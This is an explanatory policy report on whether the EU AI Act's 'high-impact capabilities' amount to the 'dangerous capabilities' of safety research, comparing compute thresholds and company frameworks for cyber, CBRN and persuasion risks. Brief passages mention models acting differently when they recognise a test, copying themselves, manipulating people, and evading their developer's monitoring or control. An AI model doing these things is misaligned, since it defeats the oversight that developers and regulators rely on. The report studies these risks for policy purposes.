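# High-impact and dangerous AI capabilities: how policy documents define them and whether they are the same thing

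## The two terms and the assumption that joins them

Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers use the terms "high-impact capabilities" and "dangerous capabilities" for abilities of advanced AI models that call for special oversight. The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other firms' products. The term "dangerous capabilities" comes from AI safety research and refers to abilities that could enable or cause severe harm, usually through cyber attack, through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or through persuasion and manipulation. This definition does not depend on how a model compares with others.

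Pistillo and Stix (2024) assumed in a footnote to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that high-impact capabilities, "though as of yet under-defined, roughly equal dangerous capabilities", and that these include but are not limited to cyber, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation. They made this assumption for the purposes of that paper and did not argue for it there. Both were researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models can deceive the people who test them. They posted the paper on 18 November 2024 and revised it on 13 December.

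The assumption was useful to them because the rules they were comparing use different terms. They wanted developers to tell government AI safety institutes about worrying abilities before releasing a model, and they surveyed the existing rules to show that these require too little information, too late. In July 2023 a group of companies promised the White House that they would publish the results of safety tests, including tests for "dangerous capabilities". Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once its model has "high impact capabilities". If the two phrases mean roughly the same thing, one can compare the promise and the legal duty directly.

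The assumption also affected how Pistillo and Stix read the Act. Under the Act, the duty to notify begins when a model meets the condition that "it has high impact capabilities". They restated the deadline as two weeks after the discovery of "a high-impact capability", and the singular suits a list of harmful abilities better than a comparison between models. In a later footnote, they defined high-impact capabilities again, as those that could lead to systemic risks. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so this second definition is circular.

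Neither author has since justified the assumption that the two terms coincide. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) leaves it to the drafters of technical standards to identify which capabilities qualify as high-impact. *Precursory Capabilities* (Apollo Research, 2025), a short summary of both papers, uses the term without defending the assumption. The disagreement over whether the terms coincide extends beyond one footnote, though it mostly arises in arguments about the wording of the Act, the design of safety tests, or how far regulation should reach.

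### Capabilities, evaluations and thresholds

A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it competently and gives it suitable tools, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, explains that developers first train a language model to predict the next word across millions or billions of documents. Skills such as translating or writing computer code come out of that training rather than being programmed individually. Developers have no full list of these skills when training ends, and some are discovered long afterwards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps, without changing the model, markedly improved its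 performance on some problems.

Capability differs from propensity, which is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely do so. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed one set of tests for whether a model could cause extreme harm and another for whether it would. In practice, it is hard to separate the two when describing a threat. For *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of how well existing tests cover the risks that matter under the AI Act, a team of experts identified which model traits contribute to which risks. They judged that knowledge becomes actively dangerous when a model can also operate computer systems and tends to disregard rules.

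An evaluation is a test for a capability or a propensity. Google DeepMind, for example, built a game called "Make-me-say" to measure manipulation. The model receives a secret word and has to steer a human partner, who does not know about the game, into saying it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside testers at the Alignment Research Center checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and OpenAI's own testers checked whether it could buy certain chemical compounds. Success in such a test shows that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A better prompt, an added tool or further training might have produced a success, and a model that recognises a test could behave differently during it.

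A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra duties or safeguards begin. The best-known examples are in the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. As Pistillo describes them, a company decides in advance what level of ability could make it too dangerous to continue without new safeguards, and tests its models for that level during development. It commits to adding protections once a model reaches that level, or to halting if the protections fall short. The ability serves as a proxy for the risk because the company is concerned about a catastrophic attack or weapon but can only test for the skill involved.

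### Training compute as a stand-in

A model can be tested only once it exists, but regulators may want to know which developers a rule covers before training begins. The usual measure for this is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because a developer can state it in advance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which it estimates would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. The paper favors such a threshold because it is simple and objective, developers can check it against their plans, and anyone who can afford that much computing can probably also afford to comply.

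Compute thresholds become outdated because developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute each year. The UK government cited research finding that, each year, better algorithms roughly halved the compute that language and vision models needed for the same performance. At that pace, three years after a regulator sets a threshold of 10^26, a developer could reach the same performance with about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the amount. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time to compensate. They also pointed out that someone could take an openly released model from below the threshold and train it further until it crossed the threshold.

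Compute predicts a model's general ability better than it predicts any particular skill. Average performance over many tasks rises fairly predictably with scale, according to the UK government, but developers cannot reliably say beforehand which new abilities a larger model will have. A compute threshold therefore suits a definition based on how a model ranks against others better than one based on harm, although regulators may set the threshold with harm in mind.

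In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined by a speed of 195 million theoretical operations per second. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* recounts that, because ordinary computers kept getting faster, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. The institute uses the term "governance misspecification" for this kind of failure, in which a law targets something measurable in place of its real aim and the two diverge. The same could happen to a law that is meant to address danger but regulates by rank.

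### Where "dangerous capabilities" came from

Two papers from 2023 did much to establish the term "dangerous capabilities" in AI policy. In May, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities listed nine such capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. They were concerned with extreme harm, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, though they conceded that these could matter too. The boundary between the two groups is blurred, because long-horizon planning is on the list but is as necessary for running a supply chain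 as for running an attack.

They also used the idea of a frontier, but kept it separate from that of dangerous capabilities. They loosely defined a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or behaviour. They expected extreme risks in the near term to be concentrated in frontier models, because a more capable model can do more kinds of things, including harmful ones, and because researchers understand new models less well. This is a prediction about where dangerous capabilities will appear, and it could turn out false without changing the meaning of either term.

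In July, Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included some of the same co-authors, made the connection part of their definition. They defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" that could turn out to have abilities dangerous enough to put the public at grave risk. (A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.) They wrote "could" because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better. One of their examples was a drug-discovery system that researchers had used to search for poisons. It produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons.

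The group did not all agree on this definition. A regulator who applies it must first judge how likely a model is to be dangerous, and some members preferred to define frontier AI simply as development that advances the limits of what models can do. Another option in their appendix combines the two approaches by regulating any model more capable than the most capable ones that testers have shown to be safe. Regulators would then select models by capability rank but use evidence about harm to set the threshold. The group found none of the options fully satisfying. One weakness of the combined rule is that a model smaller than a known-safe one can still be more capable if it has a better algorithm or better data.

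Some later definitions used rank and others used harm. For its summit in late 2023, the UK government defined frontier AI by rank alone, as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, which is very close to the EU's wording for high-impact capabilities. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes the discrepancy. A future model that is powerful by today's standards, but no longer at the cutting edge when it appears, would presumably count as frontier AI under the definition from Anderljung's group but not under the ordinary meaning of the word. More recent safety research has largely defined capabilities by harm. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether models will use harmful skills, covers 30 dangerous capabilities in four domains, chosen without regard to how a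 model ranks against others. It takes the cyber, biological and chemical capabilities from existing catalogues of hacking techniques and weapons-related knowledge, and derives another seven, including situational awareness and survival, from strategies found in biology.

### Rank and harm

The two kinds of definition can cover different things, as a comparison with cars shows. Suppose a town wants fewer road deaths. It could write a rule for the fastest cars on its roads or a rule for cars fast enough to kill. The first rule would always apply to some car, even if every car in town were slow. The second would apply to nearly every ordinary car, including an old hatchback that was never among the fastest. It would also apply to a sports car from 1970, which is no longer among the fastest but is as dangerous to pedestrians as it ever was.

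The same point holds for models, if we pretend that a single number could measure their ability. Let F be the score of the most advanced model today and D the score at which severe harm becomes possible. A definition by rank covers models at or above F, and a definition by harm covers models at or above D. While F is below D, the leading models have high-impact capabilities but no model is dangerous. Once F exceeds D, the leading models are dangerous, and so are any weaker models that score between D and F. The two definitions cover the same models only when no model scores between F and D.

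Anderljung and colleagues wrote in mid-2023 that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. If they were right, F, the level of the most advanced models, was still below D, the level at which capabilities become dangerous. The two terms therefore did not describe the same models at that time. Both levels can move. F moves whenever a company releases a better model. D can move as society improves its defences, which Anderljung and colleagues expected to change the set of models that need regulating.

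There are three positions on how high-impact capabilities relate to dangerous ones. Some people treat the two terms as one because severe harm becomes possible first in the most capable models. They can also point out, as *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) does, that a recital of the AI Act itself connects high-impact capabilities with weapons development. Others keep the terms apart because "high-impact" ranks a model against other models, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls such a rank a moving target. A law tied to the "most advanced" models can stop covering older ones that still do harm. A third group holds that danger depends on who is using the model, with what tools and against what defences, rather than on the model itself.

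## What "high-impact" means in law

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. An AI system is a product with a purpose, such as a program that scores applicants for credit, and the law calls it "high-risk" if it is used in a sensitive field. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so lawmakers chose "high-impact capabilities" as the test for which models should carry extra duties.

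### The definitions

Point 64 of the European Commission's text of *Article 3* counts a model's capabilities as high-impact if they "match or exceed" those recorded for the most advanced general-purpose models. It doesn't specify a harm, a field such as biology or hacking, or a level of skill. It also doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, so it is unclear whether a model that leads in programming but lags in everything else would qualify.

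Harm comes in with the next definition. Under point 65, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or can reasonably be expected to harm, the public's health, safety or security, fundamental rights, or society at large.
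- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the firms that build on a model and their customers.

Only the words "specific to" connect the two definitions, and the Act does not explain them. Read strictly, they cover only risks that less advanced models do not create. A risk would then stop being systemic once ordinary models could also create it, even if the harm were just as great. Read loosely, they cover any risk that comes from the kind of ability the best models have. In its published questions and answers, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". It cites Article 3(65), but the words about other models are not in that definition and correspond to a separate rule on designation in Article 51.

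The specific harms are in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duties and cannot override an article. Recital 110 lists CBRN risks, including models lowering barriers to developing or acquiring weapons. It also lists offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control over models, models that copy themselves or train other models, and disinformation. These overlap heavily with the cyber, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation examples that Pistillo and Stix gave. The recital also includes major accidents, discriminatory content and harm to privacy, which safety researchers do not usually count among dangerous capabilities.

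Recital 111 justifies regulating by rank with a causal claim. It states that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", and that a model should therefore be considered to present such risks if it has high-impact capabilities. It then repeats the definition from Article 3(64) almost word for word, again without mentioning harm.

### Two ways to read the same text

Readers who begin with the recitals tend to treat high-impact and dangerous capabilities as one subject. The lawmakers wrote about weapons and cyber attacks, explained that such risks come from high capabilities, and regulated those capabilities. The Commission presents the law similarly. When it announced in July 2026 that enforcement was about to begin, it described the extra duties for the most advanced models as a response to CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to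 fundamental rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

Mondaq's legal commentary *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) also connects general capability with danger. Its example is Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released only to vetted partners because of its skill at finding security flaws. The article attributes that skill to the model's broader ability to understand and modify complex software. If other harmful skills also come from broader ability, the most advanced models will usually be the most dangerous.

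Readers who begin with the articles can reach the opposite conclusion, that "high-impact" does not mean "dangerous". The lawmakers named several harms in Article 3(65) but none in Article 3(64), the definition directly before it. They also let a company argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk, which would make little sense if the two words meant the same thing.

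*GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine, distinguishes high-impact capabilities from dangerous ones on technical grounds. It argues that a highly efficient model could develop more dangerous capabilities with less training compute than an inefficient model just above the legal threshold. This is a good objection to using compute as the measure, but it does not show that a model's capability rank and its danger differ, because the efficient model might also be more capable overall. In that case, a better measure of rank would identify it.

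Article 3(64) defines "high-impact" as a rank. The recitals don't change that definition, but they do show that lawmakers expected severe harm from highly ranked models. Pistillo and Stix's footnote is therefore a fair account of the lawmakers' expectations, but not of the definition.

### How a model is classified

Article 51 provides two routes into the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model enters by the capability route if suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, even if nobody has identified a risk. A model enters by the designation route if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that had held its first meeting by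 July 2026.

Annex XIII sets out what the Commission must take into account when it designates a model:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, time or energy that training took
- the types of input and output, "biological sequences" being one example
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
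- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

None of these criteria mentions whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Biological sequences and autonomy come closest, and the Commission could probably consider tests for harmful skills under the heading of evaluations. The criterion on reach uses "high impact" in a different sense from Article 3(64). Under this criterion, a model is presumed to have "a high impact on the internal market" once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. So the Commission could designate a model of middling ability because many firms use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines this criterion.

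In practice, the capability route depends on a compute threshold. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Recital 111 calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and counts all compute used to improve the model before release, including the main training run, synthetic data production and later fine-tuning. The presumption in Article 51(2) is about how the model's capabilities rank against those of other models, and classification as a model with systemic risk follows from it. The recital combines these steps and presumes systemic risk directly from passing the threshold.

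The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to apply these rules. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They introduce a lower figure of 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. A model above this figure will normally count if it can generate text, speech, images or video from text, but one that can only transcribe speech will not, however much compute was used to train it. The Commission prefers compute as a measure because developers can estimate it fairly easily, but admits that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

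### Whether the threshold has changed

The 10^25 figure was meant to be temporary. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission can adopt without a new law. The Commission has not yet changed the figure. It is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the amendments made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

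If the Commission revises the threshold, it will have to decide what the threshold is for. Under Article 51(3), thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", which depends on how models compare with one another. Under Recital 111, they should be strong predictors of generality, capabilities and "associated systemic risk". These aims can conflict, because a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as developers use more compute on their best models, while one meant to track harm has to fall as better algorithms reduce the compute that any given harmful skill requires.

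### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. According to Recital 112, companies allocate compute well in advance, and under the guidelines they should therefore estimate the total before they start the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin, so the deadline can pass before the model exists. If it is below, the company should keep tracking its compute use while the model is being developed and while it is on the market.

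The guidelines also specify that the notification should mainly contain the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company estimated it. It need not include any test for a harmful skill. So on the Commission's reading, the deadline does not depend on anyone discovering what the model can do, contrary to Pistillo and Stix's paraphrase.

This reading is narrower than Article 52, which applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, however much compute was used to train it. Under the guidelines, until a delegated act adds other triggers, a company must notify only if its model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or if it modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities and uses enough compute to pass a separate threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and finds that it equals the best models on every benchmark. On the wording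 of Article 51, the model has high-impact capabilities, but under the guidelines the company has no duty to report it.

A company can contest the classification when it notifies. Article 52(2) allows it to argue that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The guidelines accept two kinds of argument.

One argument a company can make is that its model does not have high-impact capabilities after all. The company has to provide the evidence, and the Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and details such as the model's architecture, training data, context length (how much text it can handle at once) and expected use of tools. The arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. All of this evidence concerns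 how the model compares with others, and the company does not have to show that the model is harmless. If it shows that the model is well behind the leaders, the Commission considers that it has also shown that the model presents no systemic risk, because such risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities.

The other argument a company can make is that its model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. The guidelines allow for this, since they state only that such models "typically present systemic risks". The Commission thus treats high-impact capabilities as necessary but not quite sufficient for systemic risk. However, it will not accept safeguards as proof that a model presents no such risk. Classification depends on the model's capabilities rather than its propensities, so a company cannot avoid it by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or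 by planning to restrict access.

The Commission also confirms in the guidelines that it expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". It will compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. The mention of risks is odd, because a change in risk alone does not alter how models rank by capability, and the guidelines do not explain how such a change would affect the level.

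A company's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, it releases the company from the extra duties. But the company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. A company whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

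### An untested model above the threshold

Suppose a company plans to train a chatbot with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has never tested any of its models for a harmful skill. The planned compute is 300 times the figure for a general-purpose model and three times the figure for high-impact capabilities. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by RTR, the Austrian regulator, that Meta used a similar amount, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, to train Llama 3 405B.

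The company estimates its compute before training starts and has two weeks to notify the Commission. It reports a figure of 3.0 × 10^25 and explains its calculation. The law now presumes that the model will match or exceed the most advanced models, although nobody yet knows what it will be able to do. Once the model is classified, the company has to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The legal classification therefore comes first and triggers the tests for dangerous capabilities. Under a definition based on harm, the company would have to run those tests, or at least predict their results, before anyone could tell whether the definition applied.

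If the finished model turned out to be mediocre, the company could send the Commission benchmark results that place the model far behind the leading ones and ask for it to be removed from the class. If the Commission agreed, the model would lose its high-impact status even if it could still be useful to someone attacking a power grid. The Commission could return the model to the class by designation, but it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models.

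If the model instead turned out to be among the best in the world, the company could avoid the extra duties only by showing that the model presented no systemic risk. It would need evidence about weapons, hacking and the other harms in Recital 110. The company bears the burden of proof, so a lack of test results would not help, and the law would treat an untested model as risky.

### "High-impact" as a field of use

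Other governments use "high-impact" for something closer to what the EU calls "high-risk". South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines high-impact AI as systems that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operate in certain fields. These include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and loan decisions. Because the definition depends on how a system is used, it can cover a simple program that decides who gets a loan but exclude a highly advanced model used only for tasks outside those fields. A separate article of the Act covers very large models and imposes safety duties above a compute threshold.

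In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget on the government's own use of AI defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them and assess their likely effects. Because the definition depends on how the output is used, the same model may be high-impact when it helps an agency decide who receives disability benefits but not when it summarises meetings.

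## How dangerous capabilities are defined for cyber, CBRN and persuasion

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities but not dangerous ones. The working definitions of dangerous capabilities come from AI companies' safety policies, a code of practice that supplements the Act, and recent US state laws. These sources agree fairly well on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons, but disagree about whether persuasion counts as a dangerous capability.

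The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with their duties under the AI Act. The Code's rules on severe risks are in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (10 July 2025), which applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The company policies change more often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been in its second version since 15 April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using it to classify its newest model.

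OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to show how it complies with the EU's Code and with California's law on frontier AI. The two documents cover different risks and define severe harm differently.

### How much harm counts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's legal framework sets a much lower threshold, covering any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If hackers used a model to shut down a hospital network and 80 patients died, the harm would exceed the legal framework's threshold but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

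The lower figures follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. For a risk to be "catastrophic" under the law, the harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyber attack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
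- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature set a figure of 100 deaths or serious injuries in the RAISE Act, a similar law it passed in June 2025. It has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

In its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deliberately avoids the statutory definitions there and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. It gives no figure for severe harm.

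OpenAI applies a further filter. Under the OpenAI framework, the company tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI has or can build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
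- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools that existed in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from following.

Three areas currently meet all five: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts some other worrying capabilities into "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. A capability that could contribute to severe harm may therefore have no threshold because OpenAI cannot yet measure it.

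### Cyber

OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many cyber attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of security flaws useful in real attacks.

A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, with tools but without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also reaches the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target.

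If a criminal group uses a model to run familiar break-in methods against thousands of reasonably well-defended companies at once, the model is at the High level, even though a skilled human could have carried out any one of the attacks. If the model could also find unknown flaws in the software of banks, hospitals and power companies and write working attacks for them by itself, it would be at the Critical level.

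At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and its framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company first placed a model at this level in September 2026.

Another reason the Preparedness Framework gives for tracking cyber skills is that a model that can hack and work for long periods without direction might get around OpenAI's restrictions and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track the model's other risks.

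Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". "High impact" here describes the attacks, not how the model ranks. The threshold covers help to human attackers as well as automation. It doesn't specify which technical skills the model must have, so two models with different skills could both reach it if they added enough expected harm.

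The EU's Code requires companies that sign it to consider "cyber offence" as a risk, but lets them set their own capability levels. The risk covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical systems. A model can contribute by lowering the barriers for unskilled attackers or by increasing the damage that skilled ones can do. OpenAI set three tiers and took the descriptions of the upper two largely from its existing High and Critical thresholds.

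California's definition is narrower in one respect, because it requires the model to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. If a model wrote the malicious code but a human hacker directed the operation, the harm would not fit this part of the definition, however large it was. Google DeepMind's threshold would cover the model's help in that case.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. The policy is meant to cover only the catastrophic risks Anthropic prioritises most, and the company deals with other risks elsewhere. A company can therefore consider a capability dangerous without setting a threshold for it.

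### CBRN

For chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping novices with known weapons and helping experts with new ones. Instructions for making a known pathogen or nerve agent may be partly public, but a novice usually lacks the skill to follow them and to work out why a step failed. A model that supplied this skill would increase the number of people who could carry out an attack. Expert teams already have much of the skill, so a model that helped them design a new weapon might not add many attackers, but it could make the worst possible attack much worse.

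Anthropic calls its versions of these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, though its current policy describes them without the labels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace scarce human experts in developing a new weapon. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but none of the few hundred specialists in the world who could lead the work. Using the model in place of such a specialist, the team would have to be able to take a new weapon from design through to deployment, and the weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19. Anthropic last revised this threshold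 on 26 May 2026, to reflect more closely the scenario it was worried about.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI expects such a model to make terrorist attacks more likely and more frequent. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI warns that such a threat could kill millions.

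The two companies' thresholds differ in some details:

- OpenAI's High threshold refers only to creating a threat, while CB-1 also requires help with deploying it. A model that could teach a novice to grow a pathogen but not to spread it might therefore reach High without reaching CB-1.
- A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold without inventing anything new. It is enough if the model, connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the full process of engineering or synthesising a regulated biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's CB-2 always requires a novel weapon.

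Google DeepMind instead separates its CBRN thresholds by the amount of harm. The main one covers help to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in additional expected harm at a severe scale. In April 2026 it added a lower threshold for help that creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Neither threshold mentions experts or new weapons. A model that was useful only to a well-funded government laboratory would not reach either, even if the laboratory used it to design an unprecedented pathogen.

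The Code's CBRN category can include both novices and experts, because it covers lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the impact they can achieve. It also covers accidents. California's law refers to "expert-level assistance", which describes the quality of the help, not the recipient, so it could apply to either group.

The documents also differ on which weapons they include. The Code, Google DeepMind and California include all four CBRN types. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons in a research category. In its legal framework, OpenAI says that much of the information needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, that nuclear material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI therefore treats nuclear weapons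 differently because it thinks a model would remove less of what stops people from building them, and because it can't test this properly, not because it considers them less harmful.

### The baseline for uplift

To decide whether a model "helps", a company needs a baseline to compare it with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind compares its models with a baseline without generative AI. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

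A fixed baseline shows when small improvements have added up to a large one. Suppose each new model makes a novice 20% more likely to succeed at a dangerous task than the previous model did. Each step seems small, but the fifth model makes success about two and a half times as likely as it was at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). A company that compared each new model only with the previous one could pass the threshold without noticing.

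The fixed baseline also makes these definitions different from the AI Act's ranking, because a model's uplift over the tools available in 2021 doesn't shrink when a competitor releases a better model.

### Persuasion and manipulation

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that companies signing the EU's Code "must always assess", along with CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, through means such as persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. A model with these capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, according to the Code.

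OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, but the April 2025 version stopped tracking it and did not make it a research category either. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when it decided to stop testing for it specifically.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had revised its categories to apply the five criteria. It would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI would monitor how people used the models after release.

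Of the five criteria, persuasion probably fits the last one worst. A propaganda campaign usually works over weeks or months, during which other people can expose it or argue against it. It is also hard to show that a model's ability to change opinions in a test would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, introduced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The company said the addition put into practice its earlier research on manipulation by generative AI.

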